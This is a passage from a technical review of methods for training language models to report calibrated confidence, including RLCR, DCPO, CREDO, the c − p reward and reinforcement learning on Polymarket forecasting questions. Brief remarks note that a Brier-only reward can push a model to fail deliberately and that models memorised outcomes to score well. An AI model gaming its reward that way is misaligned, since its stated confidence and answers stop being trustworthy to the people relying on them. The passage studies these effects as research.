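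Training on mathematics gave a similar result. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10 on three mathematics tests, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR. Damani and colleagues improved the model's confidence estimates by first fine-tuning it on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

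They also tried the log score in place of the Brier penalty. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, with no sign of deliberate errors. But on a toy task of guessing the next random draw, the log-score model almost always declined to guess.

### Comparison with a constant report

A model can get a low ECE by reporting the same confidence every time, like the rain forecaster who always announced 50%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) makes this point about its own experiment, in which calibration rewards cut an agent's mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. The agent's success rate was 0.057, so much of the improvement came from learning the base rate.

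The same check works for RLCR. The table compares the HotpotQA-trained models with a baseline that assigns every answer in a test the same confidence, equal to the accuracy p on that test. This baseline has a Brier score of p(1 − p).

| Test | RLCR accuracy | Brier, constant report | Brier, RLCR | Brier, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Modified HotpotQA | 44.4% | 0.247 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
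| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.238 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.248 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.5% | 0.243 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.118 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.079 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.106 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's Brier score of 0.37 is what a model would get if it always stated a confidence of 1 and was right 63% of the time. Stating 0.62 every time would lower the score to 0.235, and that reduction is more than four-fifths of RLCR's improvement. Most of the improvement therefore comes from lowering the overall level of confidence to match average accuracy.

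The rest is real, and it is larger on the modified HotpotQA, where the model can detect that a passage is missing. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on the ordinary version and 0.08 on the modified one. A constant confidence could not achieve both, because accuracy differs by 18 points between the two tests and its two errors would therefore add up to at least 0.18.

On the unfamiliar tasks, RLCR clearly beats the constant only on TriviaQA. This comparison is harsh because the constant is set to each test's own accuracy, which the model could not know. But a model that stated 0.62 on all six tests would have had an average ECE of about 0.24 and a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.21 on both for RLCR. Stating the same number regardless of the question would therefore have achieved nearly all of the fall in ECE from 0.46 to 0.21.

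The RLCR-trained model adjusted its confidence to the task, but not by enough. The ECE figures imply that its mean confidence was at most 0.46 on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and at least 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%.

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models, and neither did better on that test than it would have by reporting the same confidence for every answer. OLMo-2-7B had a Brier score of 0.24 and Qwen3-8B had 0.28, while a constant confidence would have scored about 0.24 for both. AUROC was only 0.58 for both models. Oddly, they were better at separating right from wrong answers on the unfamiliar tasks, where OLMo-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.65 and Qwen3-8B had 0.71.

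### What the written analysis adds

Damani and colleagues tested whether the written analysis matters by telling the trained RLCR model to skip it and the RLVR model to write one.

| Method | HotpotQA tokens | Brier | ECE | Unfamiliar tasks Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
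| RLVR without analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement, since asking an RLVR model to reflect on its uncertainty helps only a little. But without the analysis, RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA is about what it would get by reporting the same confidence for every answer. The analysis seems to supply much of the information that distinguishes one answer from another. The test somewhat exaggerates the analysis's contribution, because the model had always written one during training.

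A second experiment also suggests that the analysis contains useful information. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness, either from the RLVR model's responses or from the RLCR model's responses with the stated probability removed. Classifiers of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR responses. At 7 billion parameters the two did about equally well, presumably because a larger classifier can find the weak points in a solution without the analysis.

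### Repeated analyses and rival answers

If a stated probability reflects a stable assessment, it should not change much when the model analyses the same answer again. Damani and colleagues sampled 16 analyses of the same solution and answer, and found that the standard deviation of the resulting probabilities was low for most questions. Averaging several analyses modestly improved the Brier score. The stated probabilities varied noticeably more across newly sampled solutions, as one would hope, since different solutions to a question can have different chances of being right.

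They also checked whether the probabilities of rival answers sum to at most 1, as they should when only one answer can be correct. Suppose a model gives answer X twice, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, and answer Y once, with 0.4. The averages are 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y, which sum to 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's sums clustered around 1, although the reward scores each response separately. On unfamiliar tasks, its sums were closer to 1 than RLVR's but still often above it, which means the model was giving high probabilities to answers that contradict each other.

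A follow-up, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers in one response, with a probability for each. Where only one answer can be correct, a formatting reward keeps the sum of the probabilities at or below 1, whereas ordinary RLCR leaves the model to learn this by itself. On questions with missing passages, a list contained 0.27 correct answers on average, compared with 0.22 for three separate responses from an RLCR model, and used about a third as many tokens. On medical diagnosis, though, the first answer in the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

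### Does calibration training cost accuracy?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. They consider an overconfident model whose more confident responses are also more often correct. Training lowers the model's average confidence by making confident responses less likely, which also makes correct responses less likely. They prove that in this case the gradients for the two goals, meaning the directions in which training would change the model for each, point partly against each other.

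The proof is weaker than it sounds. It treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, although training changes both. Suppose the calibration penalty is (C − A)², where C is average confidence and A is accuracy. If A can change too, the product of the two gradients, in the measure that Ma and colleagues use, is

2(C − A)(V − K),

where V is the variance of correctness and K is its covariance with confidence. K cannot exceed V when confidence lies between 0 and 1, so for an overconfident model the product is never negative. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap. A model that states its confidence can, in any case, keep its answer and write a lower number.

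A more practical reason to expect interference is that GRPO gives credit to whole responses, so a badly chosen probability also counts against the reasoning before it. Suppose four responses are all correct, three with a stated probability of 0.9 and one with 0.2. The first three each get a reward of 0.99 and the last gets 0.36, so the update makes the last response less likely, including its correct reasoning. If all four are wrong, the update makes the least confident one more likely, including its faulty reasoning. These effects should average out over many samples, but they make training noisier.

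Ma and colleagues avoid this with DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which uses two rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get credit only for correctness, and the tokens of the stated probability get credit only for calibration. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five tests.

| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
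| GRPO with a correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO is only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, but it is 4 points more accurate. It is less clear whether RLCR lost accuracy relative to GRPO. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence and 57.4% when it did, so RLCR trails it by either 4 points or 1. RLCR's disadvantage was clearer with the larger Qwen3-14B, where accuracy averaged 64.3% for GRPO, 59.8% for RLCR and 64.5% for DCPO. RLCR also lost about 3 points on programming tasks.

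Ma and colleagues found that confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 under GRPO. This seems to refer to sampling probabilities, because their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 over the same training, which matches their results for token probabilities. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363 as accuracy rose.

DCPO's calibration reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It is the negative of the absolute distance between the stated probability and a target. The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses in its group. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 0.85 for a correct response and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the expected distance is smallest at 0.85, not at the true rate of 0.7. Squaring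 the distance would fix this. Ma and colleagues' theorem about the method assumes a proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

Damani and colleagues had tried another kind of separation, applying the Brier penalty only to the analysis and stated probability of a model already trained with RLVR. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was only 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, so the model had learned little more than its average accuracy. They suggest that after RLVR the model's outputs varied too little for it to learn from them. DCPO trains both parts at the same time, which may be why it did not have this problem.

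### Attempts to repeat the result

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models with RLCR on mathematics and found a loss of accuracy in all three, though the amount varied greatly. The table gives averages over mathematics tests.

| Model | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RL-ARC accuracy | RLCR ECE | RL-ARC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
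| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Their own method, RL-ARC, also has the model state the probability that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is correct, the method subtracts 0.4 times the squared difference between the two stated probabilities from the RLCR reward. If the answer is wrong, it subtracts 0.15 times the square of the soundness probability. This recovered some of the lost accuracy. The penalties make the reward slightly improper, since the expected reward for an answer with a 0.5 chance of being correct is now highest when the model reports about 0.47.

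Damani and colleagues' results for individual tests are more informative than their averages. The table shows these results for their RLCR version of Qwen2.5-7B, next to the ECE of a model that always states 0.65.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | ECE of a constant 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 7% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPQA | 40% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
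| HotpotQA | 47% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Big-Math (the training data's source) | 66% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K | 90% | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The match is very close, and the Brier scores are also consistent with a constant confidence. This model apparently learned how often it was right on the training problems and reported that number as its confidence on everything else.

Lee and Lee tested RL-ARC by shuffling its stated probabilities among the answers, which destroys any connection between a probability and its answer. The Brier score rose only from 0.23 to 0.25 on mathematics and from 0.26 to 0.27 on other tasks. RLVR had scored 0.41 on mathematics and 0.50 on the other tasks. Lee and Lee correctly conclude that the gains cannot come only from a flatter distribution of confidence, but most of the gain over RLVR remains after shuffling.

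Qwen3-8B did better in the same study, where its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.51 before training to 0.76 after RLCR. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on a different set of mathematics problems and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

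Their explanation is that the model rarely states low probabilities. Before training, fewer than 5% of its responses stated a probability below 0.5, and reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. They prove that the push toward any particular number is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct and the model chooses between stating 0.95 and 0.5. If it states 0.5 half the time, the push toward 0.5 is about 0.05. If it states 0.5 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.002, or 25 times weaker, even though 0.5 is better than 0.95 by the same amount in both cases. This might also explain why a lightly tuned attempt with Qwen3-14B, described in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), left mean stated confidence at 0.91 to 0.93.

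Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning so that it uses the whole range. They sample 50 responses per question and label each with a probability halfway between its own correctness and the question's success rate, the same target as in DCPO. They then train on equal numbers of responses for each label. Fine-tuning uses log loss, so here the target does favour an honest average, although balancing the labels disturbs this somewhat. They report that starting from this model improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed similar.

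## Scoring the sampling probabilities instead of a written number

RLCR and the methods built on it reward a number that the model writes, and the model samples that number like the rest of its text. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, and the model writes "0.6" half the time and "0.8" the other half. Its average report is right, but each report is off by 0.1, so its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote "0.7". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) proves the general result that this extra penalty equals the variance of the reported number. The best policy therefore writes one numeral as its forecast with probability close to 1, and that sampling probability doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be correct.

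Another approach is to score the sampling probabilities themselves. It suits models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that might handle a letter. The model computes a probability for each option in a single step, and those probabilities are the forecast.

### Rewarding an answer with c − p

The model samples an option a from its distribution p and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pₐ is the probability the model assigned to it. An option with probability 0.7 earns 0.3 when it is right and −0.7 when it is wrong, so if it is right 70% of the time, its average reward is zero.

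A policy-gradient algorithm moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes the sampled option more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Averaged over the options that the model might sample, the update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step holds because pₐ times the gradient of ln pₐ is the gradient of pₐ, and the second follows from the rule for differentiating a square. The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so the average update is half the negative gradient of the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and credits the reward to eve-rlcd, an open project by Anthony Maio.

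Suppose a question has three possible outcomes, A, B and C, which occur 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, and the model cannot tell which will happen.

| Training rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome frequencies | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0/1 reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c − p, treated as a constant | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Maximising the average of c − p outright | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

If the model starts with equal probabilities, the 0/1 reward and c − p give the same expected update, because subtracting 1/3 from every reward doesn't change it. The updates differ when the probabilities match the frequencies. The 0/1 reward then still averages 0.5 for A but only 0.42 across the policy, so A's probability keeps rising. Under c − p, the average reward is 0 for all three options, and the updates cancel out. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found in *Balancing Classification and Calibration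 Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that RLVR does make decision-making models extremely overconfident, and they too propose adjusting the probabilities of the decision tokens directly.

The result for c − p depends on the policy-gradient algorithm treating the reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains pₐ and so changes with the model. An algorithm that took this change into account would maximise Σ pₐ(fₐ − pₐ), where fₐ is the frequency of option a. With the probabilities summing to 1, the maximum is at pₐ = fₐ/2 + 1/6, halfway between the frequencies and an even split. That distribution gets an average reward of 0.022, while the true frequencies get 0. Training with c − p uses a reinforcement learning algorithm but minimises a prediction error, so it settles at the true frequencies even though they don't maximise the reward.

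GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *SanSi* that with two options, this removes all information about how far the probability is from the outcome, and the update has the same size whichever option turns out to be right. An option that is right 70% of the time then gains more than it loses at every probability, so its probability ends up at 1, just as with a 0/1 reward. They leave out the division.

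### A test on a decision model

SanSi is a typed decision model. It takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns one probability per option without generating text. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, popularised this format. TypeSafe describes its method as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the details, so Gan and colleagues tried their own reward.

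SanSi has 1.4 billion parameters and runs each question through the same layers eight times. Its standard training minimises log loss plus the Brier score. Gan and colleagues trained a comparison version with that loss for the first 200 of 1,000 steps, then had it sample 32 answers at a time and rewarded each with c − p. They tested both versions on about 10,000 decisions from 59 sources, including 382 from which they had removed the key evidence.

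| SanSi training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, right against wrong answers | AUROC, evidence present against missing | Firm answers despite missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss + Brier | 72.0% | 0.093 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 17.5% |
| c − p reward | 71.7% | 0.076 | 0.793 | 0.919 | 21.6% |

The model lost almost no accuracy by learning from its own sampled answers. ECE was lower in all three training runs, although the average difference of 0.017 is not much larger than the variation between runs. The improvement may come from the scoring rule rather than reinforcement learning, since c − p follows the Brier score alone. When Gan and colleagues dropped the Brier score from the supervised loss, ECE rose to 0.104, which fits that explanation. The reward-trained model was somewhat worse at detecting when evidence was missing.

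Accuracy here means how often the most probable option is correct. Wagner and Abend described a conflict between always giving the best guess and reporting its probability. A typed decision model avoids this conflict because the software reads the whole distribution before choosing an option.

### When direct scoring does as well

The c − p reward estimates the gradient of the Brier score from sampled answers, but a developer who knows the right answers can compute that gradient exactly. Suppose there are two options and the right one has a probability of 0.7. The exact gradient of half the Brier score, which matches the scale of the c − p reward, raises the right option's log-odds by 0.126 times the learning rate. With the c − p reward, a single sampled answer raises them by 0.09 times the learning rate if the model samples the right option and 0.21 times if it samples the wrong one. The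 expected update is the same, but individual updates are noisier.

Antunes and colleagues at Softplan therefore train their own decision models directly, with log loss and a quadratic score such as Brier. They would use reinforcement learning only when the developer observes only the result of the action taken. For example, an office that sends a court letter to the wrong department finds out that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. The c − p reward can be computed just from whether the choice was right. They argue that the two methods reach the same optimum but do not test this. The nearly equal accuracies in the SanSi experiment are consistent with their argument.

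Their results also show that the guarantee of a proper scoring rule depends on the data. They trained a model on public datasets and invented organisations, then tested it on new synthetic questions. On multiple-choice questions, its average confidence was 0.865, its accuracy was 0.678 and its ECE was 0.188. Fitting a temperature on separate synthetic data reduced the ECE to 0.033. The same procedure raised the ECE on yes/no questions from 0.012 to 0.030, and the multiple-choice temperature worsened the model's log loss on public datasets.

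A later version sorted real legal documents into 28 types and had an ECE of only 0.011. But its labels came from another language model that Softplan already used for this task, so its probabilities are forecasts of that model's answers. They match the chance of being correct only as far as that model is reliable.

### Reading confidence from two tokens

Both systems answer in one step. A model that reasons first usually settles on an answer before it reaches the answer line, so the probability of the final token can be close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. Fan and colleagues keep the reasoning and the 0/1 reward for the answer but change how the model reports its confidence.

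They found that models that write their confidence use very few values. After training with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO, their reports were only as varied as if they had chosen evenly among fewer than ten numbers, and right and wrong answers often got the same number. The theory doesn't require this, because a model could be nearly certain to write "0.62" after one answer and "0.67" after another. The clustering existed before training, and none of the three methods removed it.

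Sampling also makes the confidence harder to train. The reward scores only the number the model wrote, so the updates are noisy, and numbers the model rarely writes get little training, as Wang and colleagues showed.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After writing its answer and an analysis of what might be wrong, the model reaches a slot for one of these tokens. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of the two. It can be any value between 0 and 1 and is computed without sampling. Training minimises the squared distance between this confidence and a target. Because the confidence is a smooth function of the model's parameters, the gradient gives both the direction and the size of the correction, so a confidence of 0.95 can move towards 0.5 even if the model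 has never reported 0.5.

The prompt tells the model to choose the "high" token if its answer is more likely right than wrong. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would always choose "high" when its chance of success was 0.7, so its probability of sampling "high" would be 1. Only the squared loss turns that probability into an estimate of the chance of success, which would be 0.7 here.

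As in DCPO, the target mixes individual and group correctness, here with groups of eight responses. Squaring the distance avoids the bias of DCPO's reward, but the target still pulls confidence towards the model's average accuracy on the question. If a response has a 0.9 chance of being right on a question that the model gets right half the time, the best readout is about 0.73. Fan and colleagues accept this bias because the mixed target varies less. In a single run with plain correctness as the target, ECE was slightly higher than with the mixed target on mathematics (0.101 against 0.094) and lower on code (0.034 against 0.052).

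They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on programming separately. The table gives averages over three runs, with each model tested on the subject it was trained on.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
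| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

The calibration advantage also carried over from mathematics to code. Models trained on mathematics and tested on code had an ECE of 0.138 with CREDO and 0.228 with RLCR. The finer scale is also useful for discarding doubtful answers. On mathematics, the more confident half of CREDO's answers was 98.6% correct, compared with 95.2% for RLCR.

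The accuracy gain looks less secure. CREDO gives more weight to responses whose outcome was far from the stated confidence, and Fan and colleagues credit this for much of the improvement. But in single runs with a weaker or stronger calibration loss, accuracy on mathematics fell from 75% to about 71%, roughly DCPO's level. ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.12 at every positive weight they tried for this loss.

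Fan and colleagues took the models that write their confidence as a number and, without retraining them, replaced the sampled digit with the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. For GRPO on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864, but ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. Even though this model's reward ignored confidence, its probabilities for the digits contained information about correctness that a single sampled digit lost.

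They also left GRPO unchanged and trained a small separate classifier to predict whether each answer was right. On mathematics this gave an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933 in the same run. On code the gap was larger, with an ECE of 0.125 against CREDO's 0.052. Much of the benefit on mathematics therefore seems to come from training a confidence estimate directly on known outcomes, whether or not that training is part of the reinforcement learning.

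### Writing out the whole distribution

Puri and colleagues train a model to write a list of answers with a probability beside each. In the three-outcome example, the ideal list would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A model trained this way should write the same list every time it is asked the question. If software sampled ten answers from a model trained with c − p, it would get A about five times, B about four times and C about once. Both models represent the same forecast, but only the second has it in its sampling probabilities.

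The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the average Brier penalty of their probabilities. With three answers and honest probabilities, an answer with chance p of being correct adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This amount is never negative and rises with p, so the reward gives no incentive to list answers to which the model assigns a probability near zero.

The method worked well on medical diagnosis, where several answers can be correct. The ECE of the first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.02 for ordinary RLCR. On programming tasks the ECE was 0.37, still poor but better than RLCR's 0.53. On HotpotQA with missing passages, it was 0.31, worse than RLCR's 0.13. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 1, although the correct answer was in the list only 27% of the time. A lower total would have earned a higher reward, but Puri and colleagues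 found that the model did not explore enough to learn this.

A typed decision model's probabilities always add up to 1 over the options it receives, so it cannot lower the total. Antunes and colleagues therefore include "none of these" as an option. In their synthetic test, the model gave that option a probability above 0.5 on only 25% of the questions where that option was the right answer, and on 2.5% of the questions where it was not.

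## Training on prediction-market questions

The training questions so far all had answers that somebody already knew. Prediction markets supply thousands of questions that don't have answers yet, such as "Will Apple launch an iPhone SE on February 19?" On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of $0.30 serves as a crowd forecast of 30%. Once the outcome is known, researchers can score both the model's forecast and the crowd's against it.

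The reward is also simpler. The model states one probability for an event it did not choose and normally cannot influence, so it can't earn more by failing on purpose. It is therefore safe to use the Brier score alone here, although doing so destroyed accuracy when models chose their own answers.

### Leakage of future information

Waiting months for each reward would be impractical, so researchers train on past questions and have the model forecast as if from an earlier date. This works only if the model doesn't know what happened. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish feature leakage, where later information gets into the material a model receives, from parametric leakage, where the outcomes were in its pretraining data. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis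 of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which measured a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes.

Leakage can spoil training as well as testing. If some of the training headlines reveal the outcome, the Brier reward favours near-certain forecasts based on headlines, and the model may then be overconfident on questions that are still open.

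In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They then tested the model on 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had been settled. In case the search service had misdated an article, they used OpenAI's o3 model to find test questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date, and removed them.

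Choosing only settled questions can leak information too. If questions ask whether something will happen by the end of the year, the only ones settled by June are those where it has already happened, so a set of settled questions contains too many with the answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They describe this check and the o3 check only for the test set, so the training data may still have some of both problems.

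They also trained on each question only once, in chronological order. Repeated passes led to severe overfitting because the model memorized the outcomes. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because a model that remembers an outcome gets the best score by reporting a probability of 0 or 1.

### A small model against o1 and the market

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model wrote its reasoning and then a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if it gave no readable number. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. They also combined seven sampled forecasts for each test question. In testing, they scored more leniently, counting a missing forecast as 0.5.

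| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained on 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than o1, a much larger reasoning model, although the accuracy difference of 0.011 was barely statistically significant. Averaging forecasts usually helps by itself, so the extra training questions may account for only part of the last improvement, from 0.199 to 0.190.

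The market was far ahead of both, mostly because of better resolution. Traders were much better at telling which events would happen, presumably because they had more information than a set of headlines. If the ensemble's average forecast in each bin was within 0.2 of the observed frequency, miscalibration (an ECE of 0.062) would add at most 0.012 to its Brier score, less than a third of the market's 0.039 lead.

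### Why GRPO pushed forecasts to 0 and 1

The first attempts with standard GRPO went badly. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, and this division removes information about the size of the error. Gan and colleagues left the division out of their c − p training for this reason.

Suppose an event has a 0.3 chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 0.28 and 0.32. The table shows the credit that the higher forecast receives. The lower one gets the same amount with the opposite sign.

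| Credit for the forecast of 0.32 | Event happens (30%) | Event doesn't happen (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.028 | −0.012 | 0 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | −0.4 |

Without the division, the higher forecast gains more when the event happens than it loses when it doesn't. This exactly offsets the event being less likely, so the forecasts stay centred on 0.3. With the division, the gain and loss are the same size, so training moves the forecasts down because the event usually doesn't happen.

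The general case is just as short. For forecasts close to some value q, raising the forecast slightly changes the reward at a rate of 2(1 − q) if the event happens and −2q if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average push is

2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q),

which is zero when q = p. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two rates into 1 and −1, and the average push becomes proportional to

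p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The forecast q has dropped out of the expression, so training keeps pushing the forecast down whenever p is below 0.5 and up whenever p is above 0.5, whatever its current value. The reward is still a proper scoring rule, but the algorithm behaves as if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is 0 or 1.

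This problem should affect RLCR less. A group of answers to one question often includes both right and wrong ones, and they share one divisor, so a large error still counts for more than a small one. In forecasting, every response in the group is scored against the same outcome, and the divisor grows and shrinks with the error.

After standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The model wrote that Donald Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, and forecast 0.000. In another response it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward without dividing, and used it for the ensemble in the table above.

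Extreme forecasts can be justified. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that half of the market questions on ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so a 7.9% share of extreme forecasts could even be too low. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are harder to defend because the model's reasoning left room for doubt.

Removing the division made the model sometimes switch between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or write fragments of nonsense. For the larger dataset, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations. Both problems became less pronounced, and 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme. The penalties don't depend on the stated probability, so the model still gets the highest expected reward by reporting its honest probability.

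### Simulated trades

Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much money the forecasts would have made. For every test question, a simulated trader bought one share at one cent above the market price, choosing "yes" if the model's probability was higher than the price and "no" if it was lower. The ensemble's shares cost $433 and earned a profit of $52, or 12%. The profit was $54 on $428 for a second trained model, which used GRPO without the division, and $39 for o1.

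A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market can still make money by trading against it, because the trades depend only on the direction of the disagreement, while the Brier score also depends on its size. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6, the market price is 0.5 and the model states 0.9. The model's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, but the simulated trader pays $0.51 for a "yes" share that is worth $0.60 on average.

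Almost all of the ensemble's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. At prices near 0% or 100%, betting against the market did no better than chance. The untrained model also made a profit, so some of these prices may have been easy to beat, perhaps because few people were trading, or the prompts may still have included some later information.

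### Better research before the forecast

Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison of Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, gave a larger model much more information than headlines provide. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how they trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions generated by a language model, all of the form "Will this event happen before that date?" Before training, search agents researched each question and summarised their findings, which were then included in the prompt.

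The model describes several scenarios, gives each a weight and specifies when the event would happen in each. The forecast is calculated from these scenarios. If one has a weight of 0.3 and a 50% chance of producing the event before the deadline, and another has a weight of 0.7 and a 10% chance, the forecast is 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22.

The reward was the Brier score, with GRPO's group average but without the division. The log score made training less stable, and Jeen and Aitchison suggest that this is because it has no bound, so that a few very large penalties make the updates noisy. They nevertheless tested the model with a log score, on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. If x is the probability given to what actually happened, Metaculus's version is

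100 × (1 + log₂ x),

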